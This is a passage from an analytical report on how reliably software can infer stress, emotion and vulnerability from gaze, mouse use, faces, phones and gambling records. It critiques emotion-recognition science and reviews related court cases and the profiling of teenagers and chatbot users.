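Denying an app access to the eye tracker may not keep gaze private. In *EyeSpy*, Maynard, Amjad and colleagues (2026) showed that an app can infer where a wearer is looking without eye-tracking data, with average errors of about one to four degrees. They compare this with the accuracy of a typical VR eye tracker. The method estimates gaze direction but not pupil size, and they did not try to infer states of mind from it. Gaze direction could still reveal which advertisement held someone's attention.

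### Stress from a mouse and keyboard

Office computers can record mouse movements and keystrokes without extra sensors. Stress affects fine motor control, so it might show up in both, but the evidence is mixed.

Freihaut, Göritz and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking stress via the computer mouse?*, had 994 people do four mouse tasks on their own computers. About half had a hard counting exercise before each task and instructions that presented the study as an intelligence test. The rest had an easy exercise and neutral instructions. Of 59 comparisons of mouse behaviour, only one remained significant after the researchers corrected for running so many tests. The best of their 24 main models distinguished the two groups with 59% accuracy.

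The extra stress was mild, with average ratings of 1.03 in the hard condition and 0.89 in the easy one, so severe stress might still be detectable. But Freihaut and colleagues also tried to predict how pleasant and how agitated each person felt, regardless of group, and did no better than guessing the average for everyone. They suspect that earlier positive findings partly reflect publication bias, since many small pilot studies never had a follow-up.

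*Computer Mouse Movements as an Indicator of Work Stress* (Banholzer, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2021), published three days before that paper, followed employees for seven weeks and found a link between stress and how people traded speed against accuracy when moving the mouse. Harder work could explain this link, because it might both raise stress and change how people use the mouse. *Different Methods to Detect Stress in Knowledge Workers*, a five-month study of 38 workers, linked strain at the start of the study to later decreases in some measures of mouse use, but not in keyboard use.

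Results also look better in simulated offices than in real ones. *An interpretable machine learning approach to multimodal stress detection* reports that models using mouse and keyboard data in a simulated office reached an F1 of 0.625 for levels of perceived stress. Naegelin, Weibel and colleagues (2025) then followed 36 office employees at work for eight weeks in *One does not fit all*. For people the model had never seen, its predictions were close to useless. Their correlation with reported stress was 0.078, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match in ranking.

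### How much personal calibration helps

Training models on a person's own data improved these results. In the office study, separate models for each employee raised the average correlation to 0.188, and choosing among algorithms and types of data raised it to 0.296. Even the higher correlation accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how people ranked their stress.

Gains in the laboratory have been much larger. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (Simon and Chetouani, 2026) used data from wrist sensors on 15 people to distinguish stress, amusement and a neutral baseline. A model trained on other people was 84.0% accurate. Letting it look up similar moments in the wearer's unlabelled history raised this to 87.9%, and training it on about 40 labelled samples from the wearer raised it to 96.2%.

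The last figure is probably weak evidence of performance in a normal week. Each sample lasted 60 seconds and a new one began every three seconds, so neighbouring samples were almost identical. If the 40 labelled samples came from throughout the session, most of the test samples would have overlapped with at least one of them. *Cross-Modality Investigation on WESAD Stress Classification* (Oliver et al., 2025), which used the same dataset, cautions that success within a single session is not evidence that a model would work in a later one.

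A model may also have to be calibrated on the same task it will be used for. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) reports that personal models inferring workload from facial movement averaged 73.0% accuracy, about double chance, when trained on eleven one-minute samples from each condition of the task. Models trained only on a separate baseline recording of the same person scored 37.2%, close to chance. A platform that had learned how someone looks while relaxing might therefore have to be recalibrated when she starts working.

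A company whose headset someone wears every day is well placed to do this. It collects unlabelled history automatically, across many tasks, and can obtain some labels without asking for them. *GazeMind* built its user profiles from about five minutes of a listening task whose difficulty the researchers controlled, without needing new users' own ratings. A game could do the same by alternating easy and hard levels. None of these studies followed headset wearers for months, so nobody knows whether daily calibration would produce reliable readings or only the weak ones that Naegelin and colleagues obtained after eight weeks.

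A platform may not need a motion model to detect hesitation. If a customer in a virtual shop spends half a minute picking up first one jacket and then another, going back and forth, the shop already has good evidence that she is undecided. Inference from movement and gaze would add most when the shop has no such evidence, for example while she is still reading the labels.

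## Emotion recognition and the scientific dispute about it

Emotion recognition software assigns an emotion label to a person based on their face, voice, body or behaviour. These labels are harder to check than claims that someone is confused. A researcher can make a question confusing and look for wrong answers, but an insult may anger one person and amuse another, and both may smile, so neither the insult nor the smile shows which emotion each person felt.

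*Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) begins with a photograph cropped to a woman's face. Her brows are furrowed, her eyes pinched tight and her mouth wide open, and she looks terrified. The full photograph shows the tennis player Serena Williams just after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open.

A program given the cropped photograph could try to predict Williams's expression (furrowed brows, pinched eyes, an open mouth), the emotion observers would attribute to her (terror), or the emotion she felt (presumably triumph). "Terror" would be a correct prediction of what observers would say but not of what she felt.

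Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, argue that researchers confuse three questions: how people produce expressions, how accurately others infer feelings from them, and how others respond to an expression's appearance regardless of what the person feels. They add that research has traditionally relied on posed faces. Researchers can't measure how well observers detect a feeling if the person in the photograph was only acting it.

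### How a recogniser is built

One common design for recognizing emotion from faces has two steps. The program first turns an image into a list of movements, usually using the Facial Action Coding System, which assigns a number to each visible movement, called an action unit. For example, action unit 4 lowers the brows, and 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. In the second step, a classifier learns from labelled examples which movements go with which emotion word. Other designs skip the list and learn directly from pixels, but they also need labelled examples.

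The main critique of this technology is *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review by five researchers, some of whom had published studies based on the assumptions they criticise. They report that programs performing the first step, identifying facial movements, agreed with expert human coders more than 90% of the time when faces were posed, well lit and seen from the front. In a 2017 competition that used less controlled images, accuracy fell below 83% and F1 below 0.65. Programs have probably improved since then, as the researchers expected. But even a program that identified every movement correctly would still depend on its labels to determine what the movements mean.

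| Source of the label | What it records | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Posing: people act an emotion | What people think the emotion looks like | Real episodes may look different |
| Induction: a film or event is meant to cause it | What the researcher expected people to feel | Viewers may feel something else |
| Observers: raters choose a word | How the person seems to others | Raters may lack context or the right word |
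| Self-report: people describe their own feelings | What the person says they felt | People forget, or can't put feelings into words |

A program trained on posed faces mostly learns stereotypical expressions. Barrett and colleagues compare two studies in which people posed emotions with a meta-analysis of faces during emotional episodes. For anger, fear and surprise, the posed faces matched the stereotypical expressions moderately to strongly, while the spontaneous faces matched them weakly at best.

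Even posed faces vary more when the actor has a detailed situation to work with. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, analysed 604 photographs of professional actors playing out scenarios. In one, a biker leaves a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley. Raters sorted the scenarios into 13 emotions without seeing the faces, and three experts coded the facial movements. The researchers then scored how closely each face matched the expected one:

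m = 2 × (action units that both faces share) / (total action units in the two faces)

The expected angry face has four action units: lowered brows, raised upper eyelids, tightened eyelids and tightened lips. An actor who showed two of these plus two unrelated movements would score 2 × 2 / 8 = 0.5. The study counted scores from 0.4 to 0.69 as moderate, so a moderate match can still look quite different from the expected face. Only fear, happiness and surprise had both a moderate match and moderate specificity. Because the actors were performing, the results are little evidence of what people do when they are really angry, but they do show that skilled actors asked to portray anger convincingly often don't scowl.

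Inducing emotions can also produce wrong labels, because people may not feel what the stimulus was meant to make them feel. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* describes an experiment in which people watched the scene from *The Shining* where Jack Nicholson attacks a bathroom door with an axe. Fourteen viewers reported only disgust, 11 reported surprise and two reported only fear. A dataset that labelled all of these viewers "afraid" would be wrong about most of them. Their faces rarely showed the emotion they reported, either. Both frightened viewers made the expected face, but only one of the 14 disgusted viewers did, and none of the 11 surprised ones did.

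Observers' labels depend on the answers they can choose from. In the largest recent meta-analysis of emotion recognition that Barrett discusses, 95% of the studies gave people a short list of options. Participants in Western countries picked the expected answer about 85% of the time, and those in cultures less similar to Western ones did so about 72% of the time. Someone who thought a scowling man was concentrating had to call him angry, disgusted or something else on the list. In a Scientific American opinion essay, *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions*, Barrett raises the same objection to a study that applied machine learning to more than six million internet videos. The study's raters could choose only emotion words, and nobody could check what the people in the videos had felt.

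A high score against one kind of label is therefore weak evidence of a high score against another. If a program agrees with observers on 90% of faces, and observers agree with people's own reports on 50%, the program must agree with those reports on between 40% and 60% of faces. If the program were improved until it matched the observers perfectly, it would agree with the reports on exactly 50%.

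### Four tests for reading a face

Barrett and colleagues set out four criteria that a facial expression must meet before anyone can infer an emotion from it.

1. Reliability: people usually make the face when they have the emotion.
2. Specificity: they rarely make it otherwise.
3. Generalisability: both of these hold across studies, situations and cultures.
4. Validity: independent evidence confirms that the person really is in that emotional state.

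For the first two, they count rates of 70% to 90% as strong evidence, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

Reliability was weak. Across 76 studies with 4,487 participants, people made the expected face in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. Sources differ on how often people scowl when angry. Barrett put the figure at about 25% in a 2019 news release from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The later essay in Scientific American gives about 35% for people in urban cultures, and includes partial scowls. On either figure, a program that relied on scowls to detect anger would miss most episodes.

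People scowl for reasons other than anger, such as concentration, but it is unknown how often, because most studies never reported how often the expected face appeared without the expected emotion. The review does give examples of poor specificity. People who are not happy can deliberately produce a Duchenne smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lips and is supposed to reveal genuine happiness. These smiles often signal submission or affiliation instead. Happy people also don't reliably produce them. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 smiled this way. Interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' reported happiness did.

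Reports of the review often reverse its main figure. *What's Not Written on Your Face*, a news item for AI developers, told readers that a scowl indicates anger only 30% of the time. The research measured how often angry people scowl, which is a different quantity. To get from one to the other requires Bayes' rule:

P(anger | scowl) = P(scowl | anger) × P(anger) / P(scowl)

Suppose a woman is angry in 5% of moments and scowls in 25% of those. If she also scowls in 5% of her other moments, she is angry 21% of the time when she scowls. If she scowls in only 1% of her other moments, the figure is 57%. So the same reliability, meaning how often she scowls when angry, can go with a poor signal or a fairly good one, depending on how often she scowls when she isn't angry. Researchers rarely collected that second rate. In both cases the scowl is informative, since it raises the chance of anger to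 at least four times the original 5%.

Evidence on generalisability was also incomplete. In 2019, Barrett and colleagues found no study that had systematically measured spontaneous facial movements during emotion in small, remote societies. Researchers had instead asked people there to interpret photographs. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, for example, consistently interpreted a wide-eyed, gasping face as a threat to attack, whereas Western textbooks label it as fear.

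Validity is the hardest criterion to meet because there is no objective test for anger. Barrett and colleagues cite statistical summaries of hundreds of experiments, which found no bodily pattern that reliably accompanies anger. When people are angry, their skin conductance may rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore have to rely on the participant's judgment, an observer's or their own.

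This last problem also weakens the critique a little. If some participants counted as angry were not angry, the reliability figures are too low. In an extreme case, where only half of the participants felt the emotion and the rest never made the expected face, the true rate would be 44% instead of 22%. That would move the evidence from weak to moderate, still far short of the 70% that counts as strong.

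### The argument over effect size

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, concluded that the six classic emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted expressions. When they counted only complete expressions, the average co-occurrence was 0.13, on a scale where 1 would mean that the predicted expression always appeared. Including partial expressions raised it to 0.23. The correlation between the strength of the reported emotion and the strength of the expression was 0.30.

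A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), accepts the numbers but rejects the conclusion drawn from them. It points out that the association is up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than about three-quarters of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality research.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. The correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions and faces are linked, which is what a psychologist might want to know, but it accounts for only 9% of the variation, so it is poor for an engineer who wants to read one person's feelings. A typical effect in social psychology would also be useless for diagnosing individuals.

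The reply also questions some of the choices about which studies to count, including the exclusion of studies that compare a person with herself at different moments. This exclusion matters more for behavioural telemetry than the argument about averages does, because people differ in how much they show, and a comparison between people mixes those differences with differences in feeling. A device that someone uses every day can compare her with her own usual behaviour.

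*Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions in competitive tennis* reports within-person correlations between felt and expressed emotion in real matches of 0.58 after won points and 0.64 after lost ones. After won points, the odds that outside coders saw a positive expression nearly doubled (a factor of 1.95) with each extra unit of felt intensity. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.30, because they cover any positive or negative expression rather than a particular textbook face. Competitive tennis is also an unusually expressive setting. Still, the results suggest that the link can be considerably stronger when the observer knows the situation and asks only whether the feeling is good or bad.

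Researchers have found less evidence linking facial movements to emotion in non-social settings. *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* tested 20 facial movements against what viewers of short films reported feeling, and only three gave significant results. Chance alone would produce about one at the usual 5% threshold.

### What rival theories predict

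Supporters of basic emotion theory hold that a small number of emotions evolved to deal with recurring problems. Van Heijst et al. (2023) report that its theorists agree on at least five: happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust. Supporters treat the scowl as the prototypical expression of anger and explain departures from it by culture, deliberate suppression and "display rules", the social norms about when to show feelings.

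The Paul Ekman Group, founded by the psychologist most closely associated with the theory, accuses Barrett of ignoring studies of spontaneous expression. One of these compared the faces of Japanese and American participants in private and in public. If people hide their feelings around others, a low rate of scowling is compatible with a natural link between anger and scowls. That would defend the theory, but it wouldn't help a company that films people in shops and meetings, because software can't detect an expression that people hide.

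The psychologists Dacher Keltner and Alan Cowen have helped to develop a newer version of the theory, in which more than 20 emotions have distinct expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* provides some of the best evidence for it. People in North America, Europe and Japan watched 2,185 evocative videos, and their reports contained at least 21 varieties of emotional experience. The researchers could use the average facial response to a video to predict the average feelings it produced "with remarkable accuracy", and facial movements had largely similar meanings across the cultures.

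The word "average" is important here, because the same study found that individuals varied a lot. Averaging can turn a weak signal into a strong one. Suppose one viewer's expression correlates only 0.3 with the typical feeling that a video evokes. If viewers' departures from the typical response are independent, the average expression of n viewers correlates with it at

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r²)

With 100 viewers, that comes to 0.95. An advertiser could therefore learn from viewers' faces which of two films people generally find funnier, but still have little idea whether a particular viewer was amused.

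Appraisal theorists break expressions into parts. An appraisal is a judgment about a situation, such as whether it is new or stands in the way of a goal. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, explain that on this view each appraisal directly produces certain elements of an expression, and observers use those elements to infer the appraisals and then an emotion. A program built on this theory would track how a face changes over time. It would first try to infer whether the person had judged an event to be unexpected and unwelcome, and then try to choose between anger and fear.

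Other researchers describe emotions by dimensions rather than categories. Doyle and Lindquist (2017) describe the view that automatic facial movements communicate, to some extent, how pleasant or unpleasant a person feels and how worked up they are. On this view, observers then use their own knowledge to supply a category such as "anger". Some cross-cultural results fit this view. Barrett and colleagues report that when Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania matched faces to stories, they did better than chance only when the wrong answer differed from the right one in pleasantness. A headset or camera might therefore be better at detecting that a customer is unhappy than whether she is angry, sad or disgusted.

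None of these theories is generally accepted. *Author Reply* (2018), by researchers at Caltech and Sorbonne University, holds that there is no mature science of emotion, or even a consensus view. The researchers suggest treating emotions as latent variables, hidden states that scientists infer from several imperfect measures at once. An engineer can do this without deciding which theory is right, but still needs a way to tell when the inference is wrong.

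### Bodies, voices and language models

Straulino, Scarpazza and Sartori (2023), in *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?*, argue that displays of emotion involve coordinated movement throughout the body, not just the face. Combining signals might make up for the weakness of each one, but Barrett maintains in her essay that voice and physiology vary as much within an emotion as faces do. If so, replacing the camera with a microphone or a heart monitor would not solve the basic problem.

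For body movement too, what a system tries to infer matters more than which sensor it uses. In *From Actions to Kinesics*, Lin and Flanigan (2025) use a neural network to infer the communicative function of people's actions from the positions of their joints. They describe this as a way to extract psychological states. But onlookers can usually agree on what a gesture communicates, even when it doesn't match what the person feels. Someone can wave cheerfully while feeling miserable, and a system could classify the wave correctly every time without detecting the misery.

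The studies of headsets and office computers in earlier sections have similar limits. The labels for the program that recognised fear, anger and joy came from the situation, and the link between head movement and pleasantness was only a correlation. The office study tested new people during ordinary work but could barely predict their stress. The evidence that movement reveals strangers' feelings in daily life is much weaker than the evidence that it reveals their identity.

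Language models that accept images, sound and video can now label emotions without being trained specifically for the task. In much of their training material, people describe how others seem to feel, so the models' answers are probably closest to an observer's judgment. If a benchmark takes its correct answers from raters, even a perfect score would show only that the model agrees with the raters. Testing whether it can identify what people feel requires asking those people.

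These models can use context, which gives them one advantage over older recognisers. Given the uncropped photograph of Williams, a model could detect the racket and the crowd. Le Mau and colleagues found that people also use context. Their raters judged the actors' faces differently after reading the scenarios.

Context can also make a recogniser look better at reading faces or voices than it is. Anyone who knows which tennis player won the point can guess which one is pleased without seeing their faces. A fair test would run the same model twice, once with the situation alone and once with the face or voice added, and score both runs against people's own reports of what they felt. The difference between the scores would show how much the face or voice adds. It might add little for a company that already records everything a customer does in a virtual shop.

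### Errors across cultures and groups

Groups can differ in how they show emotion, how raters interpret their expressions and how well the camera captures them.

Japan is the best-documented example of the first. The study of 2,185 videos found that many expressions were subtler in Japan than in North America and Europe. *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople* helps rule out an anatomical explanation. Participants could produce all of the textbook expressions when they copied photographs, but when they acted out scenarios, they clearly produced the expected face only for happiness and surprise. A program trained on American smiles would probably underestimate how much Japanese viewers were enjoying themselves.

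A rater's culture also affects which emotion they see in a face. *Anger*, a textbook chapter, describes an experiment in which only 18% to 26% of Mwani children in Mozambique chose the scowl as the angry face. Others picked the gasp, the wrinkled nose or the pout. In *Cultural facial expressions dynamically convey emotion category and intensity information*, Chen, Messinger and colleagues (2024) separate the facial movements observers use to identify an emotion from those they use to judge its intensity, and warn that cultural differences in these signals may hinder communication. A company that hires all its raters in one country will build that country's way of interpreting faces into its product.

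Disability can make emotion recognition fail in several ways. Barrett and colleagues rate the evidence that people born blind spontaneously make the expected facial expressions as between unsupported and weak. Facial muscles also differ from person to person, and some people lack parts of them. Someone with facial paralysis could be delighted while a camera records a neutral face. Self-reports don't solve the problem for people with alexithymia, who have difficulty putting emotions into words, because the labels they give may be missing or wrong.

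Some people look angrier than others at rest. Barrett and colleagues note that observers tend to distrust people whose facial structure resembles a scowl, and that defendants who look untrustworthy receive harsher sentences. Software trained on observers' judgments could easily learn the same prejudice.

Skin colour could cause errors in the same way, and the usual accuracy figures would not reveal them. Suppose raters wrongly label 10 out of 100 calm people with light skin as angry, and 20 out of 100 calm people with dark skin. A program that reproduced those labels exactly would score 100% against them for both groups, while wrongly labelling twice as many dark-skinned people as angry. Comparing accuracy between groups can reveal the bias only if the labels come from a source that doesn't share it. Lighting is a separate risk. The programs in the 2019 review did best on well-lit faces,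 and a camera that exposes dark skin badly would make facial movements harder to detect.

These findings predict where a recogniser is likely to go wrong, but they do not measure how often any particular product does. That rate could vary a lot with a product's cameras, raters and customers.

### What the critique refutes and what it leaves standing

The critique refutes the idea that software can read what people feel from a single signal such as the face. The expected expressions appear too rarely, their meaning depends too much on context, and most studies didn't measure how often the same expressions appear for other reasons. Even the critics' opponents accept that expressions of the same emotion vary. An employer who marks down a job applicant because a program detected "contempt" has no scientific basis for doing so.

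Emotions may still be detectable. Barrett and colleagues themselves suggest that combining many features, "even those that are weakly diagnostic on their own", might identify emotions better, particularly if researchers analyse each person separately. They recommend recording people across many situations and times of day, measuring facial movement, posture, gait, tone of voice, gaze and bodily changes, and noting who else is present and what has just happened. They propose this for research, but a company could collect much of the same data from someone who wore its headset or glasses every day.

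How well this would work is still uncertain. In the office study, even models tailored to each employee tracked reported stress only weakly. The tennis study found a much closer link between feeling and expression, but it relied on human coders to identify the expressions and on players to report their own feelings. A company would also need labels. It could occasionally ask users how they feel, or use an observable substitute, such as whether they quit, complain or buy. A model trained to predict purchases might never represent anger. Whether software can label emotions correctly is a separate question from whether it needs to do so to influence people.

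## Detecting vulnerability from phones, clicks and conversations

Some vulnerabilities that make people easier to harm through influence last for years, such as dementia, gambling disorder or being a child. Others come with a situation, such as bereavement or debt, and may end when it does. The briefest pass within hours. For example, a man who has just lost a week's wages at three in the morning may accept an offer that he would refuse later that morning. Months of records can reveal a lasting condition, but an operator can exploit a momentary one only by detecting it as it happens and responding at once.

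Susceptibility is how much a particular influence changes a person's choice, whether or not the change harms them. For an email offering a free bet, it is

P(bet | email) − P(bet | no email)

Suppose a betting site sends two customers the same email. It raises the first customer's chance of betting from 10% to 50%, but he stakes £5 that he can spare and enjoys the match. It raises the second customer's chance from 40% to 45%, but she is behind on her rent, and once she starts betting she loses £2,000. He is eight times as susceptible to the email as she is, but it costs him an average of £2 (0.40 × £5) and costs her £100 (0.05 × £2,000), so she is the vulnerable one. A model trained to predict whose behaviour the email changes most would pick him, while one trained to maximise revenue would pick her, even if its training data contained no label for vulnerability.

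### Depression and phone sensing

Depressed people often go out less, sleep badly and withdraw from friends, so a phone that records location, screen use and calls might detect these changes. Researchers call this use of phone data digital phenotyping, and they usually check their predictions against a symptom questionnaire.

Some reviewers are optimistic. *Harnessing Digital Phenotyping for Early Self-Detection of Psychological Distress* (2025) describes studies that identified mild depressive symptoms from phone sensors, and daily symptoms in older adults from heart rate, sleep and activity. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (2026) reports accuracies above 90% in some studies of anxiety, but also gives reasons to distrust such figures. The median study has about 60 participants, follow-up rarely lasts longer than 12 weeks, and only 2% of studies test their models on outside data.

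A method that predicts depression well in a small sample can perform poorly in a larger, more diverse one. Müller, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the same procedure to two groups of Americans in *Depression predictions from GPS-based mobility do not generalize well to large demographically heterogeneous samples*. Among 57 students, location data predicted depression with an AUC of 0.82. Among 5,262 people from across the country, the AUC was 0.57, where guessing would score 0.5.

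One possible explanation is that students at one university share a timetable, so a student who stays in her room all Tuesday has probably skipped something. In a national sample, someone who stays home all day could be a remote worker, a retired person or a parent with a sick child. But training models on more similar groups of people did not help much, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The first result may also be partly due to luck, since it came from only 57 students.

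A model may also fail on data from a different year. *GLOBEM Dataset* (2022) presents phone and wearable-sensor data from 497 people, covering more than 700 person-years, and uses it to compare 18 algorithms for detecting depression, some of them designed to transfer between datasets. The researchers concluded that both these and the other algorithms had potential but did not yet generalise adequately to new users and years.

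Even a model that works may add little to a short questionnaire. *Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety* (2026) found that phone data may reflect short-term changes in symptoms, but improved predictions only modestly once the researchers knew how severe each person's symptoms were at the start. Most of the participants were not patients, and the signal might be stronger in people who are seriously ill. The result gives doctors a good reason to ask patients about their symptoms. A company that wants to find depressed customers without their knowledge would have to rely on the weaker signal from phone data.

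The review *Distinguishing Common Digital Phenotyping and Self-Report Parameters for Monitoring and Predicting Depression* (2026) found that the best predictions came from studies that combined several sources of data, especially when they also used machine learning or modelled each person separately. Models tailored to one person also did better for stress.

Long records of one person might even give advance warning of a mood episode. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (2026) describes a year-long study in which patients' outgoing calls, number of conversation partners and screen time changed one to two weeks before a depressive episode. Fewer signals distinguished the period before mania, and a separate analysis found that no measure of social phone use significantly distinguished mania from a stable mood. People often overspend during mania, so it is the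 state a dishonest seller would most like to detect, but it may be harder to detect than depression, at least from call records.

### Typing patterns

A phone's keyboard can record the rhythm of typing without storing the words. Depression can slow people's movements, so the obvious prediction is that depressed people type more slowly. *Tapping into truth* (2025) summarises three studies that tested this:

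- Zulueta and colleagues found slower typing in people with more depressive symptoms.
- Yang and colleagues found slower typing when they followed the same people over time, but no association when they compared different people.
- Braund and colleagues found faster typing in adolescents with more symptoms, though the link was weak and disappeared after they corrected for running many tests.

As with pupil width, it helps to know what is normal for the person. A keyboard app with a record of a woman's usual typing speed might detect that she has slowed down, but without that record it can't be used to tell whether she is depressed or normally types slowly.

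How people correct their typing may reveal more than how fast they type. *Digital Phenotypes of Mobile Keyboard Backspace Rates* (2024) followed 128 adults who used a special keyboard for up to four weeks. Patterns in their backspace use were associated with diagnoses of depression and mania and with the severity of each. The association doesn't establish how often these patterns would correctly identify either condition in a new user. *Smartphone Keystroke Biomarkers as Predictors of Adverse Neuropsychiatric Sequelae After Trauma* (2026) describes the research as still "in nascent stages" but very promising.

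### What a gambling account reveals

Vulnerability is easier to detect from a betting site's data than from a phone's motion sensor, because the site records the harmful behaviour directly. Its database contains every deposit, stake, loss and login. Operators and researchers treat several patterns as warning signs. One is loss chasing, which means betting more, or depositing again, to win back recent losses. Another is night play, which may mean that gambling is displacing sleep. A third is cancelling a withdrawal before the money arrives and gambling with it instead. Each can have an innocent explanation (a nurse who works night shifts may simply be relaxing at four in the morning), so the signs are more informative together than alone. Cancelled withdrawals have largely disappeared as a signal in Britain, because in 2021 the Gambling Commission, which regulates the industry, banned online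 operators from letting customers reverse withdrawals.

In *Using machine learning to retrospectively predict self-reported gambling problems in Quebec*, Murch, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) tested how well account data as a whole identifies people with gambling problems. They compared a year of records from 9,145 customers of the province's state-run gambling site with the customers' answers to a standard questionnaire about gambling problems. Their best model had an AUC of 0.84 for moderate-to-high risk, far better than the national result for depression from location data. The most important predictors included how often people bet, how much their betting varied and how often they returned to the site. However, the questionnaire covered the same year as the records, so the study tested whether a model can recognise existing problems, not whether it can forecast new ones.

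An operator can use the same signals to help customers or to sell to them. Evidence in a lawsuit against Sky Betting and Gaming, a large British operator, describes the second use in unusual detail. According to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against ‘parasitic’ online ad profiling*, a trade press report, the company assigned each customer about 500 data points and updated them continuously. It used this data to build "propensity models", which predict what a customer will do next. One predicted whether someone who bet before matches would also bet during them, and the marketing team used it to decide whom to encourage to do so. Others predicted which bingo players would try side games, or flagged "abnormally high activity customers" so that the company could improve its offers to them.

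An employee responsible for preventing harm would want that last list too, and could get it from the same model, but would use it to phone the customers and ask whether they were all right.

### The court cases

The man who brought the lawsuit, known in court as RTM, described himself as a recovering gambling addict. He argued that Sky Betting had profiled him and sent him marketing without valid consent, and that this made him gamble and lose more between 2017 and early 2019. UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025) reports his claim that he received an average of two marketing emails a day.

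In January 2025, the High Court in London ruled in his favour. Mrs Justice Collins Rice accepted that he had clicked the buttons that signalled consent, but found that he had done so without reading the terms and while his gambling problem impaired his decisions. She concluded that he had not consented freely enough for the processing to be lawful.

The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in April 2026. Its judgment, *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), holds that consent depends on what a person outwardly does and on the context, such as how clear the company's information was, and not on the person's state of mind or vulnerability. Lord Justice Warby reasoned that under the earlier test no company could be sure of complying, because any customer might have an addiction that the company could not know about. He also rejected a compromise offered by both Sky Betting and the data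 protection regulator, under which a customer's vulnerability would count if the company knew or should have known of it.

Data protection law also requires companies to process personal data fairly. In the Court of Appeal, Warby suggested that processing might be unfair if a company knew, or should have known, that some condition had compromised the customer's ability to choose. In *Court of Appeal clears the water for gambling marketers* (2026), Adelaide Lopez, a partner at the law firm that represented Sky Betting, reports that the court went on to find RTM's consent valid and sent his remaining claims, including the fairness claim, to a different High Court judge.

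The case is good evidence that a gambling company profiled its customers in detail and used the results for marketing. But no court has determined how much the marketing increased RTM's losses, and the trial judge did not find that Sky Betting had grounds to know he was a problem gambler. The company may never have labelled him vulnerable. If so, the case resembles the revenue model in the earlier example, which picks out the woman who is behind on her rent, though it does not represent her condition.

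Cookies also mattered less than the early coverage implied. According to the evidence, Sky Betting built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions, so a customer who rejected every cookie would still have created most of their profile by betting. The Court of Appeal held that the trial judge was not entitled to find that the company had used cookies to personalise its emails to RTM.

Claims for negligence have fared no better. The family of Luke Ashton, who took his own life in 2021, sued Betfair, another betting company, accusing it of worsening his addiction (*Flutter’s Betfair unit targeted gambling addict, London court hears in landmark case*, Irish Times, 2026). The High Court dismissed the claim in November 2026, finding that the evidence did not establish that he had a gambling disorder. According to *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators’ duty of care* (Andrews,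 2026), published on the website of the defence barristers' chambers, the judge held that an operator would probably have a duty to prevent psychiatric injury only if it knew of a diagnosis, or if the customer's behaviour was so extreme that it demonstrated "a total lack of control". A lawyer quoted in *Ashton suicide ruling narrows route to negligence claims against gambling operators* (Evans, 2026) thinks the ruling matters mainly because it limits the duty in this way.

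In an earlier case, summarised in Bird & Bird's *Gibson v Betfair*, psychiatrists agreed that the customer had a gambling disorder. He still lost because the courts found that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known about it.

Under these rulings, a court needs much more certainty to hold a company responsible than the company needs to profit from a signal. A marketing team can act on a propensity score that is only somewhat better than guessing. The Ashton judgment requires something close to proof, partly because the judge accepted that operators have difficulty identifying customers at risk. They do have difficulty, but an operator would make it worse by searching for eager customers while avoiding any search for ill ones.

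### Facebook and insecure teenagers

In May 2017, the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked 23-page document from Facebook's advertising side about young people in Australia and New Zealand. According to the newspaper, the document described how Facebook could use posts, photos and other activity to work out when young users felt "stressed", "insecure" or "worthless", and when they needed a confidence boost.

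Facebook called the article's premise misleading. It said it did not offer tools to target people by emotional state, and that the analysis was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves. It also said the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the analysis to target advertisements. But the company admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review process.

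Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company could identify when 13- to 17-year-olds felt worthless or helpless, and that it shared this information with advertisers. She gave the example of a girl who deletes a selfie, which a beauty company might see as a good moment to sell her something. Meta, Facebook's parent company, dismissed her testimony as "divorced from reality and riddled with false claims".

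Both sides accept that somebody at Facebook analysed young people's emotions for marketers. They disagree about whether advertisers could use the results to reach particular teenagers. The public evidence doesn't settle this, and it includes no test of whether the emotional labels were correct or whether using them increased sales. But aggregating the data protects teenagers less than Facebook implied in its reply. If teenagers as a group feel least confident early in the week, an advertiser can buy more space on Mondays without knowing how any one teenager feels.

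### Distress and age in chatbot conversations

People often tell a chatbot about their problems directly, so its operator doesn't have to infer them from a tremor or typing rhythm. In October 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published estimates of how many users show signs of distress in a given week. The headcounts below assume 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI gave at the time.

| Sign in a week's conversations | Share of users | Approximate number of people |
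|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
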